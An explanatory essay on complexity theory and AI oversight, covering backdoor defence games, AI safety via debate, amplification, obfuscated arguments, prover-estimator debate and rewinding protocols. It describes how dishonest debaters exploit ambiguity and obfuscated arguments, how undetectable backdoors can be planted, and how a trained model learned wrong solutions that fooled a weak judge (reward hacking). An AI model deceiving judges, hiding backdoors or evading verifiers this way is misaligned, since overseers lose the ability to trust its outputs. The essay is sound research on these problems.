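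In its research agenda on complexity theory, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks whether such arguments can be made precise enough for a machine to check, even if people can't follow them. It also asks for better ways to estimate the probability of rare failures, and reports ARC's intuition that methods that don't use sampling may scale further. Early evidence is mixed. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several methods on small language models. All of them did better than plain random sampling, but the most accurate was importance sampling, which concentrates its trials on inputs likely to produce the rare output.

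### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic arguments can explain a system's behaviour only if there is a reason for it. ARC starts from the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. In 2025, ARC researcher Eric Neyman turned a version of this idea into a precise conjecture.

It concerns circuits that scramble strings of 3n bits reversibly, so that different inputs always give different outputs. The question is whether a circuit turns any string ending in n zeros into one that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros, and a random scrambling gives each a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros again. We would expect this to happen to about a thousand of them, and the probability that it happens to none is around 10^(−445). If a circuit has no such strings, its structure ought to explain why.

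The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit together with a short piece of advice, and that

1. for every circuit with no hits, some advice makes the checker accept
2. for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the reason, but it need not be a proof, because the checker may accept a few circuits that do have hits. If NP = coNP, every circuit without hits has a short proof of that fact, so the conjecture is true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP. The Security Institute lists proving the conjecture as an open problem.

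A neural network that never produces a certain harmful output, on vastly more inputs than anyone could test, would be a similar coincidence. If the conjecture is true, a short, checkable explanation could exist even if a proof does not. The conjecture provides no method for finding one, and the search might itself be intractable. ARC hopes to build the explanation gradually during training.

### Defending against backdoors

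A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a system behave differently on a special input, the trigger. Christiano and colleagues asked in 2024 when a defender can catch the trigger as it arrives, and defined the answer through a game:

1. An attacker picks a function from a known class, and chance picks a trigger from the usual distribution of inputs.
2. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger. The new function must belong to the same class and may differ from the old one on only a tiny share of inputs.
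3. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If an efficient defender usually succeeds, the class is efficiently defendable.

Every class of functions that can be PAC-learned efficiently is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the function he has received on random inputs and learns a new rule from the results. If the attacker changed one input in a million, 10,000 examples have about a 1% chance of including a changed one, so the learned rule will almost always resemble the original. The defender compares the rule's answer on the suspicious input with the function's answer. If they differ, the input is probably the trigger.

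Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method of learning such trees from uniformly random examples. But in a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of passing through more than 20 questions. An attacker who wants to change the output on only a tiny share of inputs needs many questions to single them out. The defender can read the tree and so doesn't need to learn it, and can follow each input through it and flag any that takes an unusually long path.

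Richer classes of systems are harder to verify. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some systems backdoors that no efficient method can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under similar assumptions that no efficient filter separate from the model can block harmful prompts or outputs in every case.

Nobody has shown where trained networks fall between decision trees and arbitrary circuits. The Security Institute says a central theoretical challenge is to find a natural class of functions that can be defended efficiently but provably can't be learned efficiently. Decision trees may not qualify, because someone may still find a fast way to learn them. The game also assumes a random trigger. It is harder to defend against an attacker who can choose the trigger to suit the function, or against a model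 whose harmful behaviour came from training, with no clean original to compare it with.

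## What can a limited judge check with the help of stronger machines?

The verifiers in the previous section had to search for flaws themselves. If a stronger machine does the searching, a verifier may only have to check what the machine finds, and the machine need not be trustworthy. Theorists model the judge as a polynomial-time program and ask which problems it can solve with different kinds of help. The answers range from the problems in NP to all decidable problems, but the larger classes depend on increasingly unrealistic assumptions about the helpers.

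### From a written proof to a debate

The simplest help is a written proof from the machine, such as an assignment that satisfies a formula. The judge does not have to trust the machine, because no proof of a false claim passes the check. Such proofs cover exactly the problems in NP. They cannot show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, unless NP = coNP.

Adding an opponent extends the judge's reach. Consider the quantified formula

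"there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)".

Alice claims that the statement is true and Bob claims that it is false. They go through its variables in order. Alice picks the values of the "there is" variables and Bob picks the value of the "for every" variable.

1. Alice makes x true.
2. Bob makes y false.
3. Alice makes z true.
4. The judge puts these values into the three clauses, finds that all of them are true, and declares Alice the winner.

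If Bob had made y true, Alice would have made z false and still won. She can always win by making x true and then giving z the opposite value to y, which is what it means for the formula to be true. The judge checks only one line of play, out of eight in this game and about 10³⁰ in a game with 100 variables.

The verdict is reliable only if both players play well. If Alice had started by making x false, Bob could have made y false too. The first clause would then have failed, and the judge would have wrongly concluded that the formula is false.

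Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so with optimal players and polynomially many moves, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. He can't settle problems outside PSPACE with this kind of game, because a program with polynomial memory could explore every line of play. If the number of moves is fixed, he can settle only the problems in one level of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy resembles the arithmetical hierarchy, but its quantifiers range over short strings and its test must run in polynomial time.

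### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a game of this kind. It compares existing training methods to the lower complexity classes. A system that copies people is limited to tasks people can do, as in P. A system that people reward for good results can do things they can't, such as make a simulated robot do a backflip, but only if people can recognise a good result, as in NP. But a reader might not notice a subtle flaw in a long report. In a debate, a second copy of the system earns a reward for pointing out the flaw. The first copy may reply that the objection is flawed, and so on until a person can judge the remaining point.

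The person rewards whichever debater gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

Counting primes is one example. Suppose one machine, Alice, says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and a second machine, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, her claim is about a single number. The judge only has to check her addition and test whether that number is prime.

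The same halving can settle what a simulation will do after exponentially many steps, but only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible even though the final result is extremely unlikely.

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two players who could see the whole image each named a digit, one correct and one wrong. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose the more likely of the two digits.

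| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Judge's accuracy with debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

For these figures, the liar had nine tries at each image, one for each wrong digit, and won if any of them fooled the judge. The honest player won much less often without the rule of committing to a digit in advance: 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. The liar could not misstate a pixel, and both players chose their moves by simulating thousands of games with the judge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how trained debaters would fare with a human judge.

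Human judges are slow and expensive, so the amount of a debate they must read also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the judge's checking can become part of the debate. Alice writes down the result of every gate in the circuit that performs the check. Bob then names a gate whose result does not follow from its inputs, and the judge looks at only that gate. If the circuit has a million gates, naming one takes 20 bits, and the judge reads three more for the gate's result and its two inputs. In general, the number of bits the judge must read grows only like log n for every problem that debate can efficiently settle.

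### One prover and a human judge

With the help of a single machine, a judge can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The judge does this through an interactive proof, a conversation between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time verifier that can make random choices. The prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) dates this definition to the mid-1980s and recounts that researchers soon found such proofs for every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

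The method turns logic into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and replacing "x or y" with x + y − xy, which has the right value for all four assignments of x and y. Suppose the prover claims that three of the four assignments make "x or y" true, so the four values add up to 3.

1. The prover adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is x + 1.
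2. The verifier puts x = 0 and x = 1 into this formula, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number, such as 5, and tests the formula there. The prover's formula gives 6. With x = 5, the original expression gives 5 for y = 0 and 1 for y = 1, which also add up to 6.

A prover who claimed that all four assignments work would have to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, to pass the second step. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a test at a random point almost always exposes the lie. Here the false formula gives 11 at x = 5, instead of 6. With more variables, the verifier repeats the procedure, setting each variable in turn to a random number. At the end it calculates the original expression at a single point, so it never adds up exponentially many cases. The proof for quantified formulas uses the same idea, with extra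 steps to keep the formulas short.

The last step requires the value of the expression when x is 5, a number that represents neither true nor false. The verifier can calculate this because it can see the formula. Irving points out that we can't do the same with a human judge. We can ask a person whether a clause in a contract is fair, but we have no formula for their judgment, so we can't evaluate it at inputs that aren't real clauses. Debate still works when the final check includes questions to a person whose reasoning we can't inspect, because a debate ends with an actual sequence of moves.

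A result relativises if it holds no matter which black box, or oracle, the judge and the machines can consult. The PSPACE result for debate relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not. Irving's rule of thumb is that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. He allows exceptions, such as when the judge is a program whose workings are known.

However, debate needs two AI systems, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that it also assumes the two are equally capable and one of them is truthful. They looked for proofs that need only one AI system and that relativise, meaning they still work when the computation relies on answers from an outside source, such as human judgement. No such method can work for every computation. For example, if the result is whether an odd number of a million human answers are "yes", a single wrong answer changes it, so the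 judge would have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers they use are wrong. If a computation tolerates 1% wrong answers, a prover who claims a false result must have falsified more than 1% of the answers. By checking 300 at random, the judge has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. They think robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, since people make mistakes anyway and one can ask several people and take the majority answer. But some important questions are not robust. Whether a thousand-clause contract contains anything dangerous may depend on one clause, and even if several people assess every clause, only a thousandth of their answers are about that one.

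Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made such proofs more efficient by rewinding the AI model, which can't be done with a human witness. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. A preliminary test on robust computations used the MNIST judge as the black box. The verifier typically consulted the judge about 76 times, while performing the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million consultations. A cheating prover had at most about a one in a trillion chance of success. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not restore.

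This method also doesn't rely on cryptographic assumptions, which AI systems have begun to challenge. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that purportedly refute the exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis implies that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. The exponential lower bound for reinforcement learning mentioned earlier depends on a version of it, so the bound would lose its basis if the refutation is correct.

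### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that OpenAI ran in 2019 with people as both debaters and judges. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions or pretended not to understand them. When the team made dishonest debaters commit to specific claims, the debaters exploited ambiguous wording and later said they had meant something else.

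The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question several copies of the opponent as it was at an earlier point in the debate. The copies can't communicate, so a dishonest debater must either settle every detail of the argument in advance or risk contradicting itself. This is easy to arrange with AI models, which can be copied, but the experimenters had to approximate it with teams of people.

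In theory, cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The floor-tiling problem shows how, by the same argument as for agents with separate signals. If Alice claims that a floor of a million by a million tiles has a valid layout, her copies have to answer from one fixed layout. If that layout breaks a rule anywhere, Bob asks one copy about the first tile involved and another copy about the second. The judge only has to look at those two tiles, but Bob first has to find them among a trillion.

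### Supervision schemes by complexity class

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared several proposals for supervising AI by which problems each could solve in theory. He modeled the human supervisor as a polynomial-time program and assumed that training produces a model that is optimal for its objective. By his definition, a proposal accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answers.

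| Scheme | What the model learns to do | Class it accesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Copy the human's answers | P |
| Debate | Win arguments in front of the human | PSPACE |
| Amplification | Copy the answers of a human who can consult the model | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Win arguments while its earlier copies face questions | NEXP |
| Market making, with pointers | Predict what the human will believe after another model's arguments | All decidable problems |

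These are lower bounds, so a scheme might reach a higher complexity class. For example, Hubinger first placed amplification in PSPACE and then found a proof that it reaches EXP.

The proof for amplification concerns a Turing machine that runs for exponentially many steps, say 2¹⁰⁰. The model has to answer questions such as "what is in cell j of the tape after step i?" To work out the answer, the human asks the model what was in that cell one step earlier, where the head was and what state the machine was in, then looks up the result in the machine's table. He already knows the answer for step 0. An optimal model answers every question as the human would with its help, so its answers are right for step 0, then for step 1, and so on to the end. The questions stay short because 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

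In the first version of the proof, every question contained the machine's whole tape, so the tape had to be short enough for the human to read. That limited the method to machines with polynomial memory. Asking about one cell at a time removes this limit.

Allowing questions to contain pointers, which are references to text of any length, removes the remaining limits, because the human can then follow a machine with an arbitrarily long tape one cell at a time. Market making without pointers reaches only EXP, while amplification with pointers also reaches all decidable problems. Irving notes that no real computer has unlimited memory for the pointers to refer to.

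### The assumption of optimal play

In the proof for amplification, the answer about the last step depends on a chain of 10³⁰ earlier answers, and an error in any of them can spoil the rest. The assumption that the model is optimal excludes such errors. In the discussion that followed Hubinger's classification, one critic turned this into a general objection:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P, except small instances.
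2. A model that was optimal under these schemes would solve problems outside P.
3. No physical machine can therefore be optimal under these schemes.
4. The existing arguments that the schemes are safe concern optimal models, so they don't show that any model people could actually train is safe.

For debate, the second step assumes that P ≠ PSPACE. For the schemes that reach EXP, it needs no unproved assumption.

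Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones. He didn't think this necessarily undermined the schemes, because researchers can look for guarantees that also hold for non-optimal models. Another participant compared the proofs to a proof that a learning algorithm would find the best policy with unlimited data and computation. Nobody expects to have unlimited data and computation, but an algorithm that works with them is a better starting point than one that doesn't. He also considered P a poor model of human ability, because a person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P.

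Hubinger's reply is a reasonable research plan, but it does not close the gap. Irving and colleagues had accepted in 2018 that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that nearly optimal debaters would still be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

A debate may end in the wrong verdict even with nearly optimal play, which is enough to win at chess. Suppose the question is how many primes have at most 100 digits. The judge's task is still easy, since it takes about 333 rounds of halving the range and one primality test at the end. But no known method could count those primes in a feasible time, so Bob would not know which of Alice's figures was false. A debate between limited machines therefore needs rules that let the honest side win without solving such problems.

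### Debates with real judges

Experiments can test debate without assuming optimal play. Early results were mixed. Short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not make judges more accurate. In later experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, but the benefit was less consistent when everyone had the same information.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from human judges in five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve.

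A final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Combining several judges by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among weaker AI models used as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right view than to correct a wrong one. This is evidence against assuming that the truth will be more persuasive.

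*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI models as judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

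In theory, each additional round gives debate more power, but Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. They tested models that hadn't been trained to debate, so rebuttals might still matter in training.

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy also stayed near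 its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a rebuttal round made up for this.

These results required a limit of 150 words on each critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The theorems assume a judge who checks the last line correctly, however much other text there is. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

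## What does supervision cost when the machines are limited too?

Debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly, but real debaters have limited time and memory. A dishonest debater can exploit those limits even when both sides know the right answer to the original question. Researchers have since designed rules under which a limited but honest debater can still win. Others have worked out how much of a debate the judge must read and how many messages people and machines must exchange before they agree.

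### Obfuscated arguments

A computer can often show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. For every odd prime p, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. For a 617-digit number, the test takes about 2,000 squarings, which any laptop can do. Nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to factor such numbers in general.

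Barnes and Christiano use this gap in *Debate update* to show how a debate can go wrong. In their example, Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, is prime. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. Whichever half he picks, Alice splits it again in the same way.

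The smaller factor is below the square root, about 1.6 × 10³⁰⁸, so it takes about 1,024 halvings to reach a single number. If Bob guesses each time, he reaches the factor in about one of every 10³⁰⁸ debates. In all the others, Alice wins because her last statement, "this number is not a factor", is true. Both debaters could easily answer the original question, but Alice made the debate hard by the way she divided the question. Barnes and Christiano call this tactic an obfuscated argument.

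They don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they found that debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question in their experiments with human debaters. The dishonest debater keeps adding subclaims that are probably true if his answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He soon has enough false premises to defend a wrong answer easily, and he may not know which of his subclaims are false.

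Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong step would ruin it. If one step is wrong, a randomly chosen step is still right 99.9% of the time, and the judge has to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding the error. Bob can't settle the matter by insisting there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random bits and occasionally err. They consider this a serious loss because experts are often right to be confident in conclusions they could not justify to a layperson step by step.

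### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoid the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. If her conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong. Bob goes through the steps until he finds an error, and the judge checks only that step. Bob therefore needs about as much computation as going through the argument takes, even if Alice used far more to produce it. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater and the judge both need only polynomial time.

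In the factoring debate, Alice would have to rule out about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors one by one, so she could never finish her argument. Bob could easily write out his 2,000 squarings.

Honest arguments can also become very long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a program. Under these rules, the AI must document how and why every piece of the code works, and so answer every possible objection in advance. In the original form of debate, it would have to explain only the parts its opponent questioned. Even an argument of polynomial length may be too long to write. An argument with n⁵ steps would have 10²⁰ steps for an input of length 10,000.

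### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper proposes a method that goes back to splitting claims but gives Bob an easier job. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
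2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
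5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and that judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so he has to keep his estimates consistent. Suppose he gives a claim a 60% chance of being true. The claim holds exactly when four subclaims all hold, and he then gives each subclaim a 95% chance, independent of the others, which implies that the claim is 81% likely. If Alice said his 60% was too low, she gains 0.81 − 0.60 = 0.21 on average, multiplied by the weight of that round.

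Bob can now do well in the factoring debate without knowing the factor. He assigns probability 0 to the claim that RSA-2048 is prime. When Alice splits the range, he says that exactly one half contains a factor and that each half is equally likely to contain it. When she picks a half and splits it, he gives each of its two halves a ¼ chance of containing the factor, and so on. He gives the last remaining number about a one in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being a factor, and he is almost certainly right to call it so unlikely. Alice can gain only if she knows more about where the factor lies than he does.

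The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct proof of 1,000 steps. Bob could claim that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He would then give her conclusion a probability of 0, but his estimate for each step would be off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice would gain almost nothing whichever step she picked.

The protocol therefore requires an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable at a given claim if, for every ε, whenever the answer to each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong,

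Pr[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε

however the errors are related. The proof of 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000, since errors of 0.1% per step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, at least 50 of those 200 have to be wrong. If a random 50 of them were wrong, each would have a 25% chance of being among them, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 3,000 studies in the same proportion.

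The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice splits claims d times, into q subclaims each time, and the question is n bits long. The reward available grows by a factor of ρ in each round. Apart from rare questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that:

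- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that may come up and her argument is ρ-stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. His circuit has about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates, each of which may consult Alice's strategy.

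An honest Alice always pursues the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. Because her argument is stable, his error shrinks by at most a factor of ρ per round, and the rewards grow enough to offset this. She gains more than she has lost when a human finally judges Bob's answer, or when he starts telling the truth before then and contradicts himself.

Bob's guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds even if her argument is unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can answer. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it still does not reward false ones. That is the safer way to fail, but the need for stable arguments makes the protocol unsuitable for long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

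The theorem is about averages, so Alice may still gain from a wrong answer in a particular debate. But developers could tell from her average payoff whether training had succeeded. If they trained the two machines until Alice had her best strategy, given that Bob would respond to it, she would answer almost all questions correctly, provided that the questions have stable arguments she can supply.

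The guaranteed bound on Bob's computation is high. Suppose Alice splits each claim into five subclaims, ten times in a row, and ρ is 2. If she is always right, she earns at least 1/2,048 per debate on average. If she is right 70% of the time, she earns at most 0.7/2,048 + η, so η must be below about 0.00015 to separate the two cases. For η = 0.0001, the formula for Bob's circuit gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ × n gates. By comparison, the complete tree of subclaims has only 5¹⁰ end points, or about ten million.

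The formula gives an upper limit, omitting a constant factor, so a far smaller Bob may exist. But at this size the theorem guarantees no saving over checking everything. Because η must shrink with the payoffs, the bound on Bob's computation grows like ρ^(2d), while the tree grows like q^d. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only if ρ² is less than q and the argument is very deep.

### An estimator that exists but may be hard to find

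The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a Bob who gives every combination of subclaims the same probability. If a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers by at least a margin δ on average, the proof adjusts his probabilities to weaken that test. This step repeats until no such test remains, at which point Alice can't gain more than δ per round by exploiting his errors.

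A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments to about 9 × 2^q/δ². For five subclaims and δ = 0.1, that is about 29,000. The final Bob is a fairly small circuit because it only has to apply these adjustments to the current question.

Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, and computing those answers can take exponential time. So the theorem shows that an efficient Bob exists but gives no efficient way to find him. The UK's AI Security Institute thinks the exponential step is probably unavoidable and has asked researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. Ordinary training might still produce a Bob who is good enough against the opponents he meets, but only experiments can show whether it does.

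### How little a judge has to read

If debate can efficiently settle a problem, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the input. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the machine solving the problem also receives advice of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

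In one half of the proof, Alice writes down the result of every gate in the checking circuit and Bob names a wrong one. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. The other half starts from a judge who reads a × log₂ n bits, where each bit may determine where he looks next.

1. The judge can receive at most n^a different sequences of bits, so there are fewer than n^a places where he might ever look.
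2. The debaters can leave out any round he would never look at. An honest debater imagines some move by the opponent in that round and continues from there. What remains is a debate of polynomial length.
3. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks after each sequence of bits. This table is the advice.

An ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge and this advice can therefore settle the problem, which puts it in PSPACE/poly.

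The judge can't read much less than this. If he reads k bits, his verdict can depend on at most 2^k positions in total, so he must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input. Choosing the positions at random can save him at most three bits. Proving that some problem in NP requires even log₂ n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough, because it would imply that circuits for that problem need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound anyone has proved for a specific problem in NP is about 5n.

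Even for a checking circuit with a trillion gates, the judge has to read only 43 bits. But this count treats all bits alike, even though a single bit could be a person's answer to whether a contract is fair, which might take a day's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how such questions affect the total work as an open problem.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Once Alice has written down the result of every gate, Bob can find a wrong one in polynomial time by going through the circuit. But the circuit only checks a debate that has already happened, and Bob may have needed exponential time to play that debate well. Reducing how much must be read to judge a debate therefore doesn't protect against obfuscated arguments.

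### Rewinding a single machine

The rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues has no opponent, so the question of whether an honest opponent can keep up does not arise. The prover records the whole computation, including the claimed answer to every query made to an outside source, such as a human judge. It then encodes the record in such a way that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The verifier asks for a few entries to check that the record describes a valid computation with the claimed result, and checks a random sample of the answers against the outside source.

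The prover never sends the record, so it could try to invent each entry to suit the requests made so far. To prevent this, the verifier restores the prover before every request to the state it was in just after fixing the record. The guarantee requires that each reply depend only on the restored state and the new request, so the saved state must include any random numbers the prover uses and any notes it has stored.

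In the experiment, each computation ran a digit classifier on many random six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote. The verifier queried the classifier hardly any more often as the number of views grew. It was faster than the direct computation only from about seven million views, and at 67 million it took about an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. These times understate the possible benefit, because both methods looked up the classifier's answers in a table. The number of queries would matter far more if each answer came from a large model or a person.

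Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. They selected 50 images for which the majority was clear enough to make the computation robust, so the results don't show how often real computations are robust. For a simple majority vote, the verifier didn't need a prover, since it could have estimated the result by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the answers go through further processing, and the experiment tested neither case.

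The reported figures also leave out the work of saving and restoring the prover. The protocol restores the prover before every request, which for a real model means copying its state each time. For an irregular computation, the verifier would also have to read through the whole circuit once in advance, which is worthwhile only if it checks the same circuit on many inputs.

### Messages until agreement

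All of these methods check answers against a standard that people have already settled, but people and machines may first need to work out what they are aiming for. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages they must exchange to do this.

In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with its own probabilities for the states and its own information about which state is real. An agent might send the score it currently expects, and the listeners then rule out every state in which it would have sent something else. For example, if Alice would expect a score of 0.9 only when the road is dry, a robot that hears "0.9" learns that the road is dry. The agents agree when, for every task, their expected scores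 differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that, apart from a constant factor, they need at most

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(ε² × δ²)

messages. Consider two people and one AI system with ten tasks, and let ε and δ both be 0.1. The second term is then 1,000 × 2,187 × 10,000, or about 22 billion. The first term is 90 × D. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about a million and the first term is only 94 million. With 30 features, it is 97 billion, and with 100 it is about 10³².

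The dependence on D comes entirely from the agents' different starting beliefs. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two agents who start with the same probabilities need only about 1/(δ × ε²) messages, however many states there are. For the same ε and δ, this formula gives 1,000 messages.

Nayebi also proves that if there are exponentially many tasks or agents, no protocol can avoid an exponential number of messages, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. This is plausible because the tasks may be unrelated, in which case messages about one give no information about the others. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, he shows that they can still agree with high probability, but his method takes time exponential in the number of states, agents and tasks.

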